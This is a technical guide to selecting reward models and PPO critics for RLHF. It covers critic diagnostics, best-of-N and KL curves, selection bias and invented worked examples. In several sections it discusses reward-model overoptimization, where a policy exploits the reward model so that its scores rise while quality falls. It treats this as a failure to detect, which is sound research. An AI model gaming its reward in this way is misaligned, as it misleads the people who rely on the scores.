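| FrozenLake | 61% | 23% | 68% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25% | 14% | 30% |
| Competition mathematics | 37% | 38% | 42% |

Of the switching thresholds tested between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best. Each result comes from only 32 prompts with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The experiments support rejecting a critic whose explained variance is below zero, but they don't show that a critic at 0.6 will train a better policy than one at 0.5.

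### Critics that are flat within a response

A critic can have a high explained variance just by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe a common failure of this kind they call Value Flattening. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, then cut 64 responses at 19 points each and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every cut. The Monte Carlo values often changed sharply between neighboring cuts, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

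As training went on, the critic's average prediction for a response better separated correct responses from incorrect ones. Meanwhile, a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from changes within responses. A team that tracked only the first measure would have concluded that the critic was improving.

Part of the explanation is in the critic's loss. PPO usually trains the critic to predict the same final reward $r$ at every token. For a response of $T$ tokens, with predictions $\hat V_t$ that average $\bar V$, the loss splits into two parts:

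$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - r\big)^2 = \big(\bar V - r\big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - \bar V\big)^2$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any movement in the predictions adds to it.

Despite this penalty, the true value function always has the lowest expected loss with enough data. In the earlier example with one decisive token halfway through, it predicts 0.5 and then 1 in a good response. Its average prediction is 0.75, so its loss is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The constant critic has no variance penalty, but its loss is 0.25. The penalty matters when a critic hasn't yet learned to recognize decisive tokens, because changing its prediction at the wrong tokens gives a higher loss than keeping it constant.

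Li and colleagues suggest a second cause. Neighboring prefixes share almost all their text, so they produce nearly identical updates to the critic. Thousands of such updates from one response may make its predictions more similar.

Their remedy, Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization (SP³O), trains the critic only at the points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95 percent. The rest of PPO is unchanged.

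The new critic's squared error was 36 percent lower than the ordinary critic's at the first point, 11 percent lower at the second and 21 percent at the third. These errors are measured after subtracting each response's average, so they capture changes within a response and not its overall level. Li and colleagues report them only at the three points where the new critic was trained, which may make it look more accurate than it is.

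The trained policies' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO reached 39.3 and 47.9 percent, respectively.

The variance penalty doesn't explain the results very well. The loss splits in the same way whether it covers three tokens or thousands, so training on fewer tokens doesn't remove the penalty. When Li and colleagues chose the three points at random, accuracy was 36.6 percent, slightly below ordinary PPO. Spacing the points out and including some near the end seems to matter more than using only a few.

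A flat critic, which predicts the same value throughout a response, can pass many metrics. In a made-up example, half of the prompts are easy, with a success rate of 90 percent, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10 percent. One token halfway through each response determines whether the response succeeds. The flat critic predicts 0.9 throughout every response to an easy prompt and 0.1 throughout every response to a hard one.

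| Metric | Flat critic | True value function |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, final rewards | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Explained variance, true values | 0.78 | 1 |
| Chance of scoring a successful response above a failed one | 0.90 | 1 |
| Total squared TD error per response | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of within-response variance explained | 0 | 1 |

The flat critic is also perfectly calibrated, since 90 percent of the responses it scores at 0.9 succeed. Without the second column, a team would probably accept this critic. Only the last row shows the problem. It gives the explained variance after subtracting each response's average from both the critic's predictions and the Monte Carlo values.

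In PPO, such a critic is little better as a baseline than the average reward for the prompt, which GRPO and RLOO get without training a critic.

### Ranking steps and tracking changes

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained PPO critics whose explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign of good training. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution, estimated each step's value with 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic rated the best step highest. For most of the training run, the critic of their 7-billion-parameter model did little better than chance.

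Near-ties could explain some of this. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, and when five steps are about equally good, sampling noise determines which one looks best. But averaging the rewards of nine continuations, their alternative to a critic, reliably picked the best step, so the critic was missing differences that a small sample could detect. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution, where the Monte Carlo estimates became more accurate.

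Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, gave the critic extra information. Along with the partial solution, their critic usually sees one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem, with labels. The other attempts don't affect how the policy will continue this one, so the correct prediction stays the same and Monte Carlo values are a fair test for both critics. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter policy near the end of a response, except for the last row, which covers the main types of reasoning step:

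| Test | Ordinary critic | Critic with attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a prefix from a successful response above one from a failed response | 78% | 94% |
| Mean squared error against Monte Carlo values | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Finds the best of several prefixes (adjusted for chance) | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation between predicted and Monte Carlo changes | about 0 | about 0.2 |

The last three rows use 256 continuations per prefix. The first row uses only the final outcome of each response, and a flat critic can score well on it if the pairs mix easy and hard prompts. For the third row, Liang and colleagues dropped groups of prefixes whose Monte Carlo values were too close to tell apart, which avoids the near-tie problem. Even the better critic tracks changes within a response only weakly.

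Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, checked only whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value. In one example, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, and the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, the share of changes whose direction the critic got right fell from 50.3 to 45.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

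With 128 continuations per cut, many small changes in Monte Carlo value are noise, which pushes the measured accuracy toward 50 percent however good the critic is. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only changes larger than their estimated standard error. In a comparison with a fixed policy, this raised an ordinary critic's accuracy only from 50.7 to 51.1 percent, so noisy small changes don't explain its low accuracy. The full set of tests used 5.9 million continuations.

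The paper's own critic, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), adds up a contribution from each token and converts the total into a probability. In the fixed-policy comparison, it got the sign right 52.7 percent of the time, and 53.9 percent of the time for the larger changes. This is better than the ordinary critic but still close to guessing.

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports two errors for one critic used in two ways. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs and used it as its own critic. They took 256 partial proofs and sampled 16 continuations of each. When the critic predicted the average reward directly from the partial proof, its mean absolute error was 0.211. When they had it judge each continuation after another 10,000 tokens and averaged the 16 predictions, the error was 0.065.

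Part of that improvement is automatic, because the 16 predictions come from the same continuations whose rewards define the right answer, so the two averages share much of their sampling noise. Wen, Bailey and colleagues also used a continuation's actual reward in place of a prediction if it had already ended. Still, the result suggests that a critic too inaccurate to use at one point may be useful when its predictions are averaged over several later points.

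Step-error benchmarks offer a related test that requires no sampled continuations. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, contains 3,400 mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A team can test a critic on it by treating a sharp drop in the critic's predicted value as a prediction that the step is wrong. However, a step's correctness doesn't determine its effect on value. A policy that usually corrects its own arithmetic slips loses little value when it makes one, while a correct step can lower the value a lot if it leads to a method that the policy can't carry out. A critic that predicts value perfectly could therefore get a mediocre score on ProcessBench.

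### Better critics and better policies

Liang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a selection test. They trained each of two policies with an ordinary critic, with their own critic at full size, and with a much smaller version of their own critic. The table shows each critic's explained variance against final rewards and the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Critic | Explained variance, 4B policy | Accuracy, 4B policy | Explained variance, 8B policy | Accuracy, 8B policy |
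|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full size | 0.45 | 43.5% | 0.56 | 47.9% |
| With attempts, small | 0.66 | 47.8% | 0.63 | 49.9% |
| With attempts, full size | 0.69 | 50.3% | 0.66 | 51.6% |

For both policies, explained variance and accuracy rank the critics in the same order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 36 if the two were unrelated. But three critics per policy is a very small test, and two of the three share a design. Liang and colleagues also measured explained variance during training, on responses from the policy that each critic was helping to train. A team choosing a critic before training would have to measure it on responses from the initial policy, where the order could be different.

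A critic's accuracy in predicting the direction of change is less clearly connected to the trained policy's performance. With TPPO, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.5 to 45.9 percent, although the critic's sign accuracy is only slightly above chance. Small improvements could add up over millions of tokens, or the gain could come from something the sign test doesn't measure, such as more accurate overall value levels.

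Wang and colleagues also report that, with the new critic, the sign of the training signal agreed with the Monte Carlo version 15 to 20 percentage points more often. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signal is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, and the reward is either 0 or 1. The signs can therefore disagree only if the critic predicts a value outside that range or if every sampled continuation had the same outcome as the original response. TPPO's critic predicts probabilities, so its predictions stay within the range by design.

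Wen, Bailey and colleagues used the continuation test to decide when to rely on a critic. Their method lets the critic replace final rewards on a problem only after its predictions have come close to the average reward of sampled continuations, both on recent problems overall and on that problem. When they dropped the per-problem requirement, the policy's score on a set of olympiad proofs fell from 13.6 to 13.1 percent between steps 30 and 40. A similar run that kept the requirement was at 15.3 percent by step 40. These are single runs over a short period, but they suggest that a critic with low average error can still be unusable on some problems.

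The method also relies more on an accurate critic than ordinary PPO does, because it trains on the critic's predictions without waiting for a final reward. PPO with the usual settings for mathematics uses the critic only as a baseline. How accurate a critic needs to be therefore depends on how the training algorithm uses it.

### When a reward model scores the continuations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics problems and puzzles. The proof-writing study is a partial exception because a language model graded the proofs. None of the six studies used a reward model trained on human preferences. Pan and colleagues list learned reward models among the cases where explained variance may behave differently.

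The procedure also works when a preference-trained reward model, rather than a program, scores the finished continuations. The standard error of the Monte Carlo value then depends on how widely the scores vary. If the scores of continuations from one cut have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.5 with K = 16 and 0.125 with K = 256. If PPO applies the KL penalty at each token, each continuation's reward must also include the penalties for the tokens after the cut, because the critic learns to predict that total.

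Differences between prompts can inflate explained variance even more than they do in mathematics. As described earlier, only 26 percent of the variance in the reward model ArmoRM's scores came from differences between responses to the same prompt. A critic that predicted each prompt's average score without using the response would therefore have an explained variance of 0.74, all of it from predicting arbitrary offsets between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing explained variance removes these offsets.

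The predictions of a token-level scorer such as Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling may differ from the Monte Carlo values because the scorer is inaccurate, or only because it learned from responses unlike those the current policy generates.

The more basic limit is that the test only checks whether the critic fits the reward model, so it cannot detect errors in the reward model itself. If the reward model overrates responses that end with invented references, a perfect critic will predict a high reward as soon as a response starts heading that way. The sampled continuations will confirm the prediction because the same reward model scores them.

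A team can separate the critic's errors from the reward model's by having people, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, score a few hundred of the continuations already sampled. If the critic matches the reward model's average scores but the averages from the people or judge are very different, replacing the critic won't help.

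## Running a selection from shortlist to trial training run

Scoring a reward model on stored responses takes minutes, but training a policy with it can take weeks. A team with eight candidates should therefore run the quickest measurements first and use the slower ones only on the few candidates still in contention.

1. Fix the policy, the use and the amount of optimization. The best candidate for best-of-16 may be a poor one for a long PPO run. The team has to decide how far the run will go and whether it will keep the last checkpoint or the best one. If someone later changes the policy or raises N, the selection no longer applies, and the team should go back at least to step 3.

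2. Discard weak candidates by held-out agreement. Accuracy is better at exposing bad reward models than at ranking decent ones, so the team should drop only candidates that are clearly behind or close to chance in a category that matters. As a control, it can also score the pairs by length alone. If preferring the longer response does nearly as well as the candidates do, the set is mostly testing for length.

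3. Compare the rest by best-of-N, with a judge unrelated to any of them. This makes each reward model choose among the extremes of the policy's own output, without any training. The warning sign is overoptimization, with the judge's score falling as N grows. People should also check a few hundred of the judge's decisions, because if they often disagree with it, the comparison means little.

4. Run short training trials with the last two or three. Best-of-N never changes the policy, so it misses failures that appear only once the policy moves. The Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested did best under best-of-16 and then barely improved the policy under PPO. If two runs with the same reward model differ as much as runs with different ones, the trial hasn't settled anything.

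5. Choose the critic last. A critic predicts one reward model's scores for one policy, so until the team has chosen both, it has no fixed target to test a critic against. In PPO trials, each finalist's critic can start as a copy of that reward model. A critic whose predictions barely move within a response has failed. Best-of-N, RLOO and GRPO don't need this step.

### The best-of-N curve

One set of samples gives the result for every N. The team samples, say, 64 responses per prompt, and the judge and every candidate score all of them. Sort one prompt's $M$ responses by a candidate's score, lowest first. The response in place $i$ is the best of a random subset of size $N$ with probability

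$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Averaging the judge's scores with these weights gives the expected quality of the best-of-N response. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind. The curve is noisiest at N = 64, where only one response per prompt has any weight.

The KL divergence follows from a similar argument. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N makes that response $N u^{N-1}$ times as probable as before. The average of $\log u$ over the winning responses is $-1/N$, so

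$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.84 nats for N = 16 (2.77 − 0.94), 3.17 nats for N = 64 and 5.93 nats for N = 1,024.

The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, and the bound can be loose when the policy has few possible responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. A policy that writes one of two answers with equal probability behaves this way. The formula is therefore safe to use for long free text, but it can greatly overestimate the divergence for yes-or-no questions.

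### Reading a trial

The most informative plot of a trial shows the judge's score against the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve given earlier, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward, $R$, followed a different curve:

$$ R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

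A larger $\alpha$ means faster early improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The researchers found these forms by trying many. The best-of-N form, which they proposed from data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form can't hold at the start of a run, where its slope is infinite. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

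In an invented example of two reward models under reinforcement learning, the fast one has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.45$, and the steady one has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.27$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, fast model | Gold gain, steady model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 36 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 1.91 |

The curves cross just after 9 nats. A team that stopped its trials at 4 nats would choose the fast model, and a run to 36 nats would then gain 39 percent less than it would have with the other model. Stopping the run at the fast model's peak would not make up the difference, because that peak is only 1.53.

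The trial has to go about as far as the planned run, because extrapolating from a shorter trial is too imprecise, even though $R/d$ plotted against $\log d$ should be a straight line. For example, if the team measures the gain at 1 and 4 nats with a standard error of 0.05 each time, the predicted gain at 36 nats has a standard error of 0.6, nearly as large as the gap between the two models.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so reaching 36 nats takes only about three times as many steps as reaching 4. They also found that the penalty acted like early stopping and didn't change the gold reward at a given divergence. A trial could therefore use a weaker penalty to reach the same divergence sooner, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

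### What changes the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the reward model, its training set and the policy, as well as the KL penalty. Larger reward models gave higher peaks and smaller declines. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. This supports using held-out measurements to compare candidates within one family.

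They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where the peak gold reward grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the square root is uncertain for that model, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

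In their theory, the KL divergence worth using also grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about one or two more nats. A candidate trained on little data is thus more likely to resemble the fast model in the table. However, the experiments selected or reweighted responses from the initial policy instead of training new ones, so the figure doesn't apply directly to PPO, which uses much more KL divergence for the same gain.

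The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. In the DPO summarization experiments described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter policy declined almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter policy held up much better. The policy also serves as the reward model in DPO, so the difference may again come from reward model size. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. With a weak KL constraint, most of their 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best a quarter of the way through the data.

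No fixed KL limit is safe for every policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, in training with an entropy bonus instead of the usual KL penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at KL divergences that a smaller and a larger policy reached without collapsing. The team should use the KL divergence to decide when to check the judge's score, and stop training when that score stops rising.

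The team should choose N so that best-of-N sampling raises the reward model's own score by as much as training is expected to. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between this score and gold reward was similar for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. If scores are normally distributed, a rise of 2 standard deviations corresponds to about best-of-27, and a rise of 3 to about best-of-450.

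### The best of many is partly lucky

Suppose twenty candidates all have a true accuracy of 75 percent, and the team tests each on 1,000 pairs. Each measurement has a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top candidate will score about 77.6 percent even though it is no better than the others.

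Testing every candidate on the same pairs reduces the effect. If their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, the expected top score is 76.8 percent.

Even when candidates differ in true accuracy, the leader's measured lead overstates its true lead on average. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, only about 35 percent of a candidate's measured lead over the average is real. A candidate that scores 3 points above average is probably about 1 point better than average.

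The team should keep a second held-out set of preference pairs unused until it has narrowed the shortlist, then score the finalists on it. The luck that helped them become finalists doesn't carry over to these new scores. The team should use the new scores alone, because averaging them with the old ones would bring back some of that luck.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also tends to overstate its quality. Suppose a trial's true win rate stays at 50 percent throughout, and the team judges twenty checkpoints on 500 prompts each. If the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will appear to win about 54 percent of the time, on average. Raychev and colleagues report both each run's peak and the average of its top five checkpoints. The average is less affected by a single lucky measurement.

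### How open projects have chosen

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which used a preference-trained reward model. The team used the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, partly to keep the recipe reproducible. It reports no comparison with other reward models, but it did compare sets of training prompts by running trials.

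Those trials contradicted the measurements on stored responses. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was widest on HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, and narrowest on HH-RLHF, at 4.2. But training on HelpSteer3 prompts raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team used HH-RLHF for the final run, after a first attempt with its unfiltered prompts had damaged coding and instruction following.

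Chang and colleagues also found that the reward model couldn't reliably judge prompts with complicated constraints. Checking its benchmark scores by category would have given some sign of this. On RewardBench 2, it scores 94 percent on safety but 50 percent on precise instructions, and most other leading reward models score even lower on precise instructions.

During the final run, the team tracked the training reward, the reward model's score on a separate set of prompts, and response length. Both scores came from the reward model in use, so neither could have revealed overoptimization. The win rate judged by Claude Sonnet 4 is the outside evidence. At iteration 29, the checkpoint the team released, it had risen from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points.

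So the choice turned out well, even though the policy and reward model came from different families. It may not have been the best available, because GLM-4.5-Air, another model trained from the same base, still scores 60.3 percent on creative writing. Chang and colleagues say they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

The Nemotron-Cascade project, described earlier, trained policies with several reward models, and Raychev and colleagues did the same with two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold evaluator on held-out stories, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold evaluator also answers immediately, which may have favored the judges that did the same. In a separate test, partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate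 versions. A team that trains its own reward model should therefore consider saving a few earlier checkpoints as candidates.

### Rechecking as the policy moves

A selection made on the initial policy's responses becomes less reliable as training goes on. At set points in the run, the team should sample new responses, have people label them and measure again.

Two kinds of pair are useful. Pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the initial policy show whether the improvement is real. If the reward model's scores imply that the new response wins 85 percent of the time but people prefer it only 60 percent of the time, the policy is exploiting the reward model. Pairs with both responses from the current policy show whether the reward model still ranks responses correctly. Accuracy on these pairs may fall just because the responses have become more alike, so the team should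 also measure the runner-up reward model's accuracy on them.

If the check fails, the team can retrain the reward model with the new labels. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. For the fast model above, reaching 16 nats in four rounds would raise the gain from 1.5 to 4.0. This estimate is probably far too optimistic, because it assumes that every round starts afresh with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

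In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a simulated labeler. Overoptimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the initial policy each round was safer because policies that continued from an overoptimized one often failed to recover.

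### An invented selection among eight candidates

In this invented example, a team plans to train a general assistant with PPO to about 25 nats and keep the final checkpoint. The run will take 12,000 GPU-hours.

The team first measures accuracy on 1,500 pairs. It drops candidates 7 and 8, which are more than 3 points behind the leader, and candidate 3, which is at chance on coding. It then runs best-of-N on 500 prompts with 64 responses each and measures the gains in standard deviations of the judge's score.

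| Candidate | Accuracy | Weakest category | Best-of-4 gain | Best-of-64 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 71% | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 77.3% | 69% | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 51% | – | – |
| 4 | 76.4% | 70% | 0.74 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 68% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 75.6% | 67% | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 72.9% | 64% | – | – |
| 8 | 70.2% | 58% | – | – |

Candidate 5 reached 1.08 at best-of-16 and then declined, which rules it out. Candidates 2 and 6 trail candidate 1 on every measure. That leaves candidate 1, which has the highest accuracy, and candidate 4, which is clearly better at best-of-64 but comes from a different base model than the policy.

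On 600 fresh pairs, candidate 1 scores 76.7 percent and candidate 4 scores 76.0. The gap has shrunk from 1.7 points to 0.7, with a standard error of 1.6, so it is too small to choose between them on accuracy.

The team trains with each finalist, using small batches and a weak KL penalty to reach 25 nats for 1,500 GPU-hours. The judge compares the results with the initial policy's responses on 1,000 prompts:

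| KL divergence (nats) | Win rate, candidate 1 | Win rate, candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 55% |
| 9 | 63% | 58% |
| 16 | 67% | 57% |
| 25 | 69% | 54% |

Repeating both runs with new seeds gives 67 and 56 percent at 25 nats, so the gap is much larger than the variation between runs. People prefer the policy trained with candidate 1 in 62 percent of 400 direct comparisons. The team chooses candidate 1, but candidate 4 would have been the right choice if the team had planned to use best-of-64.

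Next, the team trains three critics to predict candidate 1's scores and tests them on sampled continuations. Two have similar explained variance overall, but one of them explains almost none of the variance within a response, so the team chooses the other. During the full run, the team rechecks candidate 1 twice, with 300 new pairs each time.

| Stage | Human judgments | Labeling cost | GPU-hours |
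|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 1,650 | $3,300 | 20 |
| Best-of-64, with a check of the judge | 300 | $600 | 100 |
| Fresh pairs for the finalists | 600 | $1,200 | 5 |
| Four training trials | 400 | $800 | 6,000 |
| Three critics | 0 | $0 | 275 |
| Two rechecks | 600 | $1,200 | 10 |
| Total | 3,550 | $7,100 | 6,410 |

The selection takes about half as much compute as the run itself. Full runs with all eight candidates would have taken 96,000 GPU-hours.
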